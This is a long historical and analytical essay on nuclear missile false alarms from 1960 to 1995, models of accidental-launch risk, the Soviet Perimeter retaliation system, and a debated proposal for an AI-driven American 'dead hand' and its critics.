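Machines have falsely reported missile attacks many times. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater obtained a count of the false reports for 1979 and the first half of 1980, after American computers twice falsely displayed Soviet missiles in the first week of June 1980. The alarms of those two years are the best documented of the nuclear age, thanks to the senators' report and the White House and Pentagon memos that the National Security Archive published in a 2020 collection. The evidence on the other well-known cases is thinner, and for the two Russian cases it consists largely of recollections.

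### How often an alert brought people to the telephone

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) lists four command posts that received American warning data: NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command in Colorado that assessed the data; Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon's command centre; and a reserve centre in Maryland. When a sensor detected a possible missile, duty officers at the four posts conferred in a "missile display conference". If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, senior officers joined them in a "threat assessment conference", and the first steps to protect forces began. A "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president.

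| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

There were about four routine conferences a day in 1979 and twelve a day in early 1980. Hart and Goldwater trace them to physical events that the sensors had detected, or to staff moving and reconfiguring the sensors. Some things on the ground and in the atmosphere give off heat like a rocket's, and a satellite set to filter them all out might also miss a missile.

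A 1969 White House paper predicted perhaps one false alarm a year from the new satellites. Whether that was a good forecast depends on what counts as a false alarm. In eighteen months there were 147 conferences about a possible threat, but only four went to the second level. The table also leaves out false data produced by faulty computers and communications equipment. NORAD officials thought this happened two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of it before June 1980.

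Two of the four serious conferences are little known. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom's *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) reports that one of three West Coast radars had indicated with high confidence that a submarine had fired a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The rules called for a higher-level call that would have included Brzezinski and secretary of defense Harold Brown, and the duty staff considered making it. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom wondered what to do with the four or five minutes he had left and found the experience "chilling".

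Hart and Goldwater attribute that alarm to a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit. But two days after the event, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that further investigation had made a falling object seem less likely, and that the radar's software was supposed to distinguish falling objects from missiles. The senators may have relied on a later finding, or they may have given the neatest explanation available.

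In the other case, in March 1980, Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands for training, and one had an unusual projected path. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, noted that the area it might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The sensors had correctly detected a launch, but the missile's destination was uncertain.

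### Exercise data on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* points out that the same attack appeared at all four command posts, so it did not look like a local glitch. The screens matched because they all displayed the output of one NORAD computer, a common-cause failure. The attack pattern did not reveal the error either, because the data came from a simulation designed to be realistic.

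Direct lines from the sensors exposed the error. According to Brown's account to President Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), officials at SAC and the Pentagon noticed contradictions in less than a minute. The infrared satellites and the radars were working normally and had detected nothing, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight. The conference judged the attack spurious in under six minutes.

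By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's emergency command aircraft for directing a nuclear war, without him on board. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces also raised their readiness. The Union of Concerned Scientists says missile crews went to heightened readiness and bomber crews went to their planes. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, citing the *New York Times*, reports that missile bases went on a low level of alert. In a secret memo, Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered any nuclear force to raise its readiness. His account is more believable because he had good reason not to mislead the president, but he was also defending his department. According to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*, a collection of official records, Carter wrote on the memo, "This was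 a serious mistake and should have been reported to me immediately." Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, complained that nobody could tell from the memo what had happened.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that staff were testing NORAD's new computers with simulated attacks, and that the simulation got into the live display by a route NORAD could never reproduce. Newspapers blamed a technician who had loaded a training tape, but months later NORAD's commander still did not know whether to blame a person, the computer or both. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but was refused for lack of money.

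Brown assured Carter that a recurrence was impossible, because nobody could now connect the test computer without warning everyone concerned. Less than four months later, a simulated target caused another conference in a way the new rule did not cover. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) describes a test at a radar site not yet in service, where the system treated one simulated object as real. NORAD convened a missile display conference a minute after the simulation began. A NORAD general was watching the test, and nothing came of it.

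### The three o'clock call

The best-known story about the November 1979 false alarm may describe a different night. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) places these calls during the November alarm and adds that Brzezinski meant to recommend immediate retaliation.

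Historians have doubted the date since the 2020 documents came out. The Arms Control Association, which first published that essay, revised it in March 2020 to reflect them. The November alarm came mid-morning, Washington time, while the alarm of 3 June 1980 came at 2:26 a.m. Odom listened in on the conference that night, and the false counts included 200 missiles and then another 2,020, close to Gates's figures. This evidence is circumstantial, and the two events may have merged in memory.

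On either date, the duty officers had good reason to doubt the attack within two or three minutes. If Gates's account is right, the alarm reached Brzezinski faster than news of that doubt, and he came close to advising the president on a warning that people below him had already stopped believing.

### A failed chip, June 1980

NORAD sent a continuous test message to the other command posts so that each could tell its line was working even when there was no attack to report. The message had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip in the small computer that prepared these messages began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random, so the command posts received false reports of attack.

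The first sign came on 28 May, when a display at SAC showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Nobody acted on it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's report to Carter, makes it possible to reconstruct what happened six days later.

| Time after the first false reading on 3 June | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
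| Under 2 minutes | SAC sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and the duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| Shortly after | A display shows 220 land-based missiles, all of which have supposedly already landed |
| 32 minutes | A threat assessment conference, called in the meantime, ends |
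| 33 minutes | SAC stands its crews down |

Hart and Goldwater's interviews identified three signs that the warning was false: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. The last sign had been absent in November, when the screens misleadingly agreed. Brown told Carter in *False Missile Alerts* (1980) that the right people had recognised the false reading within two or three minutes. But it took half an hour for everyone to stand down, about the flight time of a land-based missile from the Soviet Union.

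SAC had telephoned NORAD early on, and NORAD's staff replied that they had no sign of any missiles. They could not explain what SAC's screen showed, because their own display received its data by another route and they could not see what they were transmitting. NORAD was running this part of the system open loop, sending messages hundreds of miles without checking what arrived.

SAC readied its bombers before resolving the contradiction because its instructions required it. In the 1950s and 1960s some bombers were always in the air. By 1980 they waited on the ground, and as Brown explained to Carter, SAC therefore had to prepare them on any warning, however unlikely it looked. The low threshold for acting was sensible because preparing the bombers took little effort and was easy to reverse, while losing them on their runways would have been a serious and irreversible loss.

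The launch of an aircraft in the Pacific is harder to defend. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But Pacific Command's procedure was to send up its airborne command post in response to the conference itself. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, and stayed up for several hours.

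NORAD then tried to find the fault by running its computers exactly as they had been on 3 June. On 6 June the error came back. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, and a software trap NORAD had installed to catch a repeat did not detect it at once. Crews started their engines again. Odom's White House note of that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that this time the alarm did not reach the second level of conference and the president's emergency aircraft did not move. NORAD reported almost immediately that it had no confidence in the data, and SAC stood down after 17 minutes. *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), by the NORAD officer Budura, lists what the three incidents had in common, including the same computer configuration and sudden jumps to large numbers such as 200 and 2,020.

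NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack report, added mathematical checks for corrupted data, and installed a screen showing what it was sending to other command centers. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officers now had to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data before readying the bombers. It is slightly less certain that engineers had found the true cause, because in July Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected chip to fail again.

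### How close the alarms of 1979 and 1980 came to a launch

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June incidents had brought the United States nowhere near nuclear war, because trained people evaluated the data at every stage and many more steps were required between starting engines and attacking. The evidence from those two nights strongly supports this conclusion. Hart and Goldwater also worried that the same staff, while searching for the source of stray data, might have missed a real attack that followed. Brown feared that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

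According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the same faults could have had worse consequences during a crisis, or if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test. The second possibility was plausible, since real submarine missile launches had led to a conference in March and the chip failed in late May. Sagan also thought that defence officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes to avoid examining how they had designed the system. Blair worried that the requirement to confirm an attack before launching had weakened as launch under attack became part of American war plans in the late 1970s.

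After Soviet leaders read about the November alarm in the press, Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter to complain that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought Washington could hardly blame Moscow for worrying and said such false alarms were "not a rare occurrence". In June 1980 reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might detect the American precautions and respond with their own, which could lead each side to keep escalating. An official would give no assurance that this wouldn't happen, and said he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

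### The moon and the dead lines

Twenty years earlier, operators had far less to check an alert against. On 5 October 1960, the new warning radar at Thule, Greenland, reported dozens of missiles after detecting the moon rising over Norway. A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. An echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds, and by then the radar has sent more pulses, so a computer can match the echo to a later pulse and place the object much closer than it is.

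NORAD went to its highest level of alert, according to an account that Gulf News credits to the Union of Concerned Scientists. No infrared satellites existed to check the radar warning against. The most quoted evidence against an attack was political and came from outside the warning system. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, which made a Soviet attack that day seem unlikely. Papers at the National Security Archive describe the error as quickly understood, and the available accounts are not much more precise about the timing.

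The alarm of 24 November 1961 was set off by failed communication lines, not a sensor reading. SAC's headquarters in Nebraska lost its lines to the radar at Thule, and when the staff tried NORAD, those lines were dead too. The lines were supposed to be independent, so a simultaneous failure by chance seemed nearly impossible, and an attacker would be expected to destroy the warning sites first. SAC ordered crews across the country to go to their bombers, start the engines and wait.

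Within minutes, SAC had reached a B-52 flying near Thule, and its crew had confirmed that the base was still there. The lines were supposed to be separate, but they all ran through a single relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

The staff's reasoning was sound given their belief that the lines were independent. But the lines shared a relay station, so two dead lines were no stronger evidence of an attack than one. Nothing in the silence could have corrected the staff's mistake, but the aircraft could because it provided a feedback channel that did not pass through Colorado.

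A better solution, the Bomb Alarm System, was already under construction and was in full operation by 1962. It had optical sensors around cities, bases and the warning radars, designed to report the flash of a nuclear explosion in the instant before the blast destroyed them. With such a sensor at Thule, a line that failed without first carrying a flash report would probably have meant a fault. But the reports travelled over telephone and telegraph lines, so a line that was already down when the bomb went off could not have carried one. The system closed in 1967.

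### Satellites in 1983, radar in 1995

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system that had recently entered service reported the launch of an American land-based missile, then four more. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had caused the warnings. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false.

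Petrov had no authority to launch anything and could not have prevented others from doing so, but he could decide what assessment to pass up the chain. He later said he judged the warning false because a real American attack would hardly begin with five missiles and because he did not trust the new system, though he put the odds at about even. Soviet ground radars would have detected real missiles some minutes later, once the missiles had risen above the horizon, but they detected none. Unlike the American officers of 1979, Petrov had to give his assessment before a second sensor could have confirmed or ruled out an attack. Most of this account rests on interviews he gave years later, and there is no Soviet counterpart to Brown's memos to check them against.

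Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, has doubted that a satellite warning alone could have led to a Soviet launch, because the leadership would have looked for confirmation from the radars. If he is right, a different report from Petrov would have brought frightened people to their posts, but they would probably have gone no further once the radars detected nothing. That seems the more likely outcome, but Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner at the start of that month, and relations with Washington were about as bad as they had been since 1962. In those conditions, leaders whom the satellite centre had told to expect missiles might have taken an ambiguous radar echo as confirmation.

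On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a large rocket rising off the Norwegian coast on a path that looked like that of a missile from an American submarine. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Moscow about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crew. The alert went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

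*False Alarms, True Dangers?* (Barrett, RAND, 2016) suggests that Russian officers took a single rocket seriously because they feared a high-altitude explosion, whose electromagnetic pulse would disable their electronics ahead of the main attack. Within minutes, continued tracking showed that the rocket was moving away from Russia, and it came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch. How close Yeltsin came to any decision is disputed. The alert reached a higher level than any American one on record, though it began with one object on one type of sensor.

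### Turning the record into a probability

Several researchers have used incidents like these to estimate the chance of an accidental nuclear war. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) asked how likely a false alarm in a crisis was to stay unresolved for longer than leaders had to decide. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) built a broader model in which false alarms arrive at random and each one has some chance of passing every later check. They based the model's inputs on the incident record where they could and estimated the rest, including the chance that leaders would launch.

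Barrett's RAND study uses a fault tree, a diagram that works back from an unwanted outcome to the combinations of events that could produce it, to show how a false alarm could lead to a launch. In calm times, this requires a mid-level false alarm, a decision to promote it to a high-level one, and leaders who then choose to launch. In a crisis, a launch can also result from low-level alarms that would normally be dismissed but that nobody can resolve before the deadline for a decision.

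Written as a formula, with letters chosen for this purpose, the expected number of mistaken launches per year is

(1 − *c*) × *M* × *p*₁ × *q*₁ + *c* × (*M* + *L* × *u*) × *p*₂ × *q*₂

Here *c* is the share of time spent in crisis, *M* and *L* are the yearly numbers of mid-level and low-level false alarms, and *u* is the share of low-level alarms that outlast the decision time. The chance of promotion, *p*, and the chance that leaders launch, *q*, each have one value for calm and one for crisis.

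If threat assessment conferences stand for mid-level alarms and conferences about possible threats stand for low-level ones, the Senate counts give *M* = 2.7 a year and *L* = 98 a year. The other values have to be assumed. Suppose crises take up 1% of the time, officers promote 10% of alarms in calm periods and 30% in crises, leaders launch in response to 1% of promoted alarms in calm periods and 10% in crises, and 1% of low-level alarms outlast the deadline.

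| Assumptions | Yearly chance of a mistaken launch |
|---|---|
| As above | 1 in 270 |
| Leaders never launch in calm times | 1 in 910 |
| Half of low-level alarms in a crisis outlast the deadline | 1 in 55 |
| Leaders are ten times less likely to launch, in calm and in crisis | 1 in 2,700 |

The results differ by a factor of nearly fifty, even though the number of false alarms is the same in every row. They show why published estimates vary so widely, and why a better count of false alarms would do little to narrow the range. None of the results should be taken as an estimate of the real risk.

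The deadline is an especially difficult input to apply. On 3 June 1980 duty officers recognised the error in two or three minutes, but the conference ended after 32. Under the 3.5-minute deadline in the 1981 Pentagon study of a submarine attack, the duty officers' judgement came in time but the formal conclusion came far too late. The November alarm, which took somewhat under six minutes to assess, might also have missed the deadline.

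The chance that officers would escalate a threat assessment conference to a missile attack conference is also hard to estimate. None of the four threat assessment conferences was escalated, but with so few cases, that would happen about 6% of the time even if officers escalated half of all such alarms. No American president was asked to decide in any of these incidents, so they provide no evidence of what one would do.

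Barrett identifies two inputs as decisive: how often the two countries are in a crisis and how ready Russia is to launch on warning. He also doubts that better technology has steadily reduced the danger. By November 2015 Russia had only one working early-warning satellite. A country with few satellites has fewer sensors that can go wrong, but it also loses the reassurance of a working satellite that watches the American missile fields and detects nothing. That kind of check ended the alarm of November 1979. In one of Barrett's scenarios, a lone satellite detects flares near American missile silos and is then destroyed by orbital debris. The operators have to decide whether the loss of signal is an accident or part of an attack, much as SAC's staff did in 1961.

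### What a machine would have done

The record of false warnings is incomplete, and the gaps probably make the warning systems look more reliable than they were. NORAD kept no log of equipment faults before June 1980, and the alarm of 28 May did not become public until 2012. False warnings during the Cuban missile crisis remained almost unknown for many years, and most of the Soviet files are closed.

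The absence of a full nuclear exchange from the record of false alarms is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because few people would be left to study the record if one had happened. Even without this bias, the record would prove little. If the risk of a mistaken launch were a constant 4.4% a year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of getting from 1960 to 2026 without one.

None of the six cases tests a system that responds without people. The closest examples are the standing rules that officers carried out largely by rote. Under SAC's rule, crews went to their bombers on both alarms in June 1980, within two minutes in the first case. Under Pacific Command's rule, an aircraft took off in response to an attack that NORAD had already ruled out. Each rule was tied to a chosen signal, either a number on a screen or the calling of a conference, and because that signal was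 present, a machine programmed to launch on it would have launched.

A designer could reply, with some justification, that nobody would build such a machine. A program that required direct readings from both satellites and radars would have ignored the exercise data and the failed chip, since the sensors had detected nothing on either occasion. It would also have ignored the moon, the sunlit clouds and the Norwegian rocket, each of which fooled only one kind of sensor. It might have handled these particular alarms more quickly and calmly than people did. But that rule is easy to write now that the past failures are known. In 1961 SAC's staff also believed that their lines were independent, and they were corrected by a bomber crew over Greenland that no procedure had listed as a sensor.

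## The Soviet Perimeter system and the case for automatic retaliation

In January 1985 the Soviet Union put into service a system called Perimeter, designed to get a launch order to its missiles even after an attack had killed the leadership and destroyed the normal communication lines. The evidence suggests that people kept the final decision to launch, although many Western writers, who call the system the Dead Hand, have described it as able to start a nuclear strike by itself. Perimeter is still the closest known system to automatic nuclear retaliation, and by most accounts it treats a loss of communication with the leadership as a sign that the leadership has been killed.

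### From the switch to the rockets

The most detailed public account comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who helped develop Perimeter and later explained it to Western journalists. Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Udar vozmezdiya* (2026), an article in the Russian parliament's newspaper, quotes his description. The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the Cold War arms race, describes the last steps. Together they give this sequence:

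1. A senior official switches the system on during a crisis. Until then it is largely dormant.
2. The system monitors seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. If the sensors indicate an explosion, the system checks for a working link to the General Staff's war room. If it finds one, and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour pass without further signs of attack, it shuts down, because officials who could order retaliation are presumably alive.
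4. If every link is dead, launch authority passes at once to the officers on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the usual chain of command.
5. The officers decide whether to fire the command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. As the rockets fly across the country, they broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

The command rockets are the best-documented part of the system. According to RBC's *Chto takoe sistema "Mertvaya ruka"*, an explainer from a Russian news outlet, a secret government decree of 1974 assigned work on them to the Yuzhnoye design bureau, partly because planners feared that jamming would block ordinary command links. In a test in November 1984, a command rocket transmitted an order to a heavy missile in Kazakhstan, whose warhead landed on a range in Kamchatka. Western satellites recorded the two launches about forty minutes apart, and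 nobody thought them unusual. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) places the command rocket's launch at Kapustin Yar in southern Russia, while RBC places it near Polotsk in Belarus.

The United States had a similar relay. TWZ's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* describes rockets that were in service from 1963 until about 1991. Once a person decided to fire them, they could broadcast a launch code over the American missile fields.

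The evidence for the sensors and the link test comes mainly from Yarynich, with partial support from other former Soviet officials. Yarynich lists seismic, radiation and pressure sensors, while Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* lists seismic, light and pressure sensors. Accounts of the crew also differ, though both versions leave the decision to a person. Hoffman describes three duty officers in a globe-shaped bunker, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a magazine article based partly on Yarynich, says one man decides.

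### How automatic it was, and is

Much of the argument about Perimeter confuses a machine that decides to retaliate with machinery that carries out a human decision without further help. In 1993 Bruce Blair described a system in which officials would switch on the dead hand in a crisis. If ground sensors then detected an attack on Moscow and the links to top commanders broke, the system itself would signal the command rockets to launch. Pavel Podvig, in Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), replied that Blair had conflated separate things. He agreed that individual missiles could launch without their local crews, but said this had little to do with an automatic decision to retaliate. By 2007 Blair was calling the system semi-automatic.

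Former Soviet officials contradicted each other when American researchers interviewed them in the early 1990s. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said the country had a system that would launch everything automatically once someone had activated it in a crisis. Viktor Surikov, from a missile research institute, said that designers had developed such a system but that the head of the General Staff rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Andrian Danilevich, a General Staff adviser, also said the military had rejected automatic triggers as too dangerous. Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee adviser, said the dead hand was operational by the early 1980s but not completely automatic.

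The interviews are a weak source for exact wording, which matters here. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, who collected them in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, explain that some records are transcripts of tapes, while others are notes or summaries that the interviewer wrote from memory. Many of the Soviet interviewees disliked being recorded.

Podvig has better evidence in a 1985 Central Committee document by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the department responsible for the arms industry. Belyakov complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system, which the leadership would activate in a crisis "with a notification to the adversary". Perimeter went on duty in January of that year. Belyakov may have had a larger system in mind, but his complaint would be odd if Perimeter was already fully automated.

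Perimeter's designers considered a more automatic version. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) recounts Podvig's description of this version, in which the leadership would have activated the system in advance and the command rockets would then have launched unless an order to stop arrived within a set time. Planners dropped this version because they might have been unable to stop it. Podvig writes that in the version they deployed, the rockets launch only on a human order from a central or reserve command post.

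A joint investigation by *The Sunday Times*, the Dossier Center and the Danish outlet Danwatch revived the dispute in September 2026. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) draws on more than two million Russian procurement documents. They show that between 2018 and 2024 the military bought large amounts of steel and cement and over 600 kilometres of cable for Object 1335, a command bunker inside a mountain in the Urals. The journalists concluded that Russia had reactivated Perimeter. Podvig told *The Insider* that the building work was real but that "nothing was ever deactivated".

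Alexander Kazakov, a political philosopher on a Russian foreign-policy council, agreed with Podvig on that point. Belkin (2026), in *Ekspert Kazakov*, quotes him as saying that Perimeter had been modernised but had always worked around the clock. This seems to contradict Yarynich's description of a dormant system, but both could be true if crews staffed the bunkers and maintained the rockets all year without anyone activating the transfer of launch authority.

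Procurement records show what the military bought for the mountain, but not what rule its computers follow. The investigators' best evidence about the rule comes from Russian officers. Colonel Y. Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on combat duty in 2023, and the retired general V. G. Khalin wrote in 2026 that it had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike". "Automatic" could mean that the computers decide whether to strike, or only that no local crew has to turn a key once someone else has decided. Khalin's remark is a reason to be less sure that Podvig's description still holds, but it does not disprove it.

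### What could satisfy the conditions by mistake

Yarynich describes Perimeter as doing nothing until a nuclear weapon has exploded, and this is its main protection against false alarms. None of the well-known false warnings between 1960 and 1995 would have met that condition. A rising moon, a faulty chip or sunlight on clouds can set off a missile warning, but they do not shake the ground or release radiation. The relay station failure of 1961 would have passed the test for dead communication lines, but it would not have registered as an explosion.

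Each condition can still be met falsely, and the errors differ in how easily anyone could catch them.

| Condition | What could satisfy it falsely | What could expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| The leadership has switched the system on | A false missile warning, or a misreading of the other side's precautions | Later radar readings, if a link still works to switch the system off |
| A nuclear weapon has exploded in an attack | A large meteor, for some sensors; an accident with one of the country's own warheads, for all of them | Radiation sensors, for the meteor; only outside information, for the accident |
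| The leadership is dead | A power failure, jamming, sabotage or a cut cable | A second link that shares no equipment with the first |
| The duty officers approve | The same sensor readings and the same dead lines | A report from outside, or time |

The disagreement about sensors matters for the second condition. The meteor that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 produced a bright flash, a blast wave that broke windows and a seismic signal. All three kinds of sensor on Beudot's list would have detected it, but the radiation sensors on Yarynich's list would not. A reactor accident could raise the radiation reading, but it would not produce readings like those of a nuclear blast on the other sensors.

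A real nuclear explosion that leaves the leadership alive is harder to deal with. It might be an accident, or a limited strike that leaders would not want to answer with full retaliation. The sensors would correctly detect the explosion, leaving the link to the General Staff as the only automatic check. But the explosion could also destroy the communication lines for that link, so the two conditions are not independent.

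Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour of severe crisis carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills the leadership and cuts every link, and a 1 in 2,000 chance of a single explosion that leaves the leaders alive. If the links fail after the explosion only through an unrelated fault, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, about 1 in 2,000 transfers of authority would be a mistake. If the explosion itself cuts the links a fifth of the time, about 1 in 11 transfers would be a mistake.

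The duty officers are supposed to catch such a mistake, but in the accounts of Yarynich and Hoffman, they get the decision because they cannot reach anyone who knows more. They can add judgement, but they see the same sensor readings and the same dead communications link, so they have no new information to check the alert against. They would have more time than officers under launch on warning, who must decide before the warheads land. Perimeter's crew would take over after an explosion and could keep trying other channels. How long they could wait would depend on their orders, which are secret, and on whether more warheads were coming.

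The design also determines what happens when a communication line fails. In the abandoned timer version, a fault that blocked the order to stop would have led to a launch. American missile crews answer a prompt from their missiles every six hours. If they miss a reply, according to TWZ, the missiles start listening for a launch command from an aircraft, and they launch only if they receive a valid one. In Yarynich's version of Perimeter, a broken line passes the decision to people in a bunker. This is safer than the timer, but silence has a much greater effect than it does in the American system.

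### Relief from the pressure to launch

Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely. A Soviet leader who received a missile warning could switch the system on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if the attack was real and killed everyone with authority to order it. Hoffman also describes Perimeter as a way to spare the leader from having to decide within minutes whether missiles were coming, because someone else would decide later, when the answer was obvious.

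The best argument for such a system is that guaranteed retaliation later raises how likely an attack must be before launching immediately makes sense. If waiting during a real attack would do as much extra harm as launching on a false alert, the threshold for launching is a 50% chance of attack. If the guarantee cuts the harm from waiting to a tenth of the harm from a false launch, the threshold rises to about 91%. A leader who thought an attack was 70% likely should launch in the first case and wait in the second.

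Perimeter's secrecy also fits Yarynich's account. The public first learned of the system from Blair in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. A secret system can reassure the leaders who know about it but can't deter an enemy. Belyakov wanted to tell the adversary about his fully automatic system, which suggests he meant it as a deterrent.

Perimeter may not have relieved much of the pressure on leaders to launch quickly. It protected the launch order but not the missiles, so a leader who waited could still lose the missiles in their silos. Danilevich said that better early warning and faster missile launches had made an automatic trigger unnecessary, so at least one senior planner treated a quick launch as an alternative to it. If the Soviet Union kept both, leaders still had the option of a quick launch, which Perimeter was supposed to spare them.

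No leader is known to have used Perimeter to buy time. The system was not yet on duty during Petrov's false alarm in 1983. In 1995 the alarm over the Norwegian rocket reached Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, but the usual accounts do not mention Perimeter. Yarynich's claim plausibly describes what the designers wanted, but it comes largely from one of them.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

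Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, proposed in 2019 that the United States build its own dead hand using artificial intelligence. *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, which they published in War on the Rocks five years later, restates the case. It argues that new weapons are shrinking the time between detection and impact, and that the president would have less than ten minutes to make a decision he or she has never practised.

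Under the proposal, the president would go through a comprehensive set of attack scenarios with advisers soon after an election and choose a response to each in advance. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the president the chosen response that best fits the attack. In automatic mode, it would detect incoming weapons, match them to the closest scenario and authorise the chosen response without further approval from the president. The president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary.

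Lowther and McGiffin propose safeguards against error. For each task, several algorithms of different designs would examine the data, and all of them would have to agree before the system passed the result on. If they disagreed, a person would step in. The system would also keep the present requirement for both infrared and radar detection.

Manual mode is easier to defend. Presidents could rehearse without giving up the decision, and a choice made calmly in peacetime may well be better than one made in six minutes. Automatic mode removes Perimeter's most important safeguard, because it can respond to incoming weapons before anything has exploded. This makes it a form of launch on warning with no person to stop it. A president who chooses a response in advance cannot know whether a future alert will be true. During the false alarm of October 1960, an important reason for doubt was that Khrushchev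 was in New York, which few designers would have thought to include in a list of scenarios.

Using several algorithms protects against an error in one of them, but not against bad data that they all receive. In November 1979, when exercise data appeared on NORAD's live displays, different algorithms reading the same computer's output would probably all have classified it as a large attack. Lowther and McGiffin's design therefore gets far more of its protection from the separate sensors than from the artificial intelligence.

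The proposal immediately drew criticism. Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener, who favour a conservative approach to AI in nuclear command, thought the call for an automated response system was too vague, but they also objected to people simply dismissing it as crazy. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) collects the wider objections. Even most researchers who expect AI to improve early warning want a person to decide on nuclear use. There is also almost no data from real nuclear wars on which to train a system.

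Designers' own fears can also bias the data. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. Its operators mainly fed it information that fitted their existing beliefs about American aggression, and its biased results contributed to the Soviet nuclear alert of 1983. A dead hand would also be a target for hackers. In war games that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, some groups of players could exploit a computer weakness in the enemy's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of those groups launched a nuclear attack.

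TWZ points to another weakness in the case for a dead hand. American missile submarines already form the core of the country's ability to retaliate, and they do not have to fire before warheads land. They still need an order to fire, but a relay like Perimeter's rockets could carry a human order just as well as an automatic one.

### Tied hands

Another argument for automation is that it makes threats believable. A state that uses nuclear weapons against another nuclear state risks its own destruction, so an adversary may doubt that any leader would carry out a nuclear threat. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a player can gain by giving up choices. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, only the other can swerve to avoid the crash.

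Schelling's other example is two climbers roped together. One climber's threat to jump is hard to believe because both would die, but moving closer to the edge makes an accident more likely, and the other climber may give in to prevent one. An automatic launch system could work in both ways, because it would take the final choice away from a leader who might back down, and it might also launch by mistake.

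Removing the human override strengthens the threat of retaliation, but the main objection is that nobody can then correct an error. A leader who can cancel a launch after discovering a false alarm can also cancel it out of fear, so an override makes the system safer but weakens the threat. If both sides remove the override, neither can back down.

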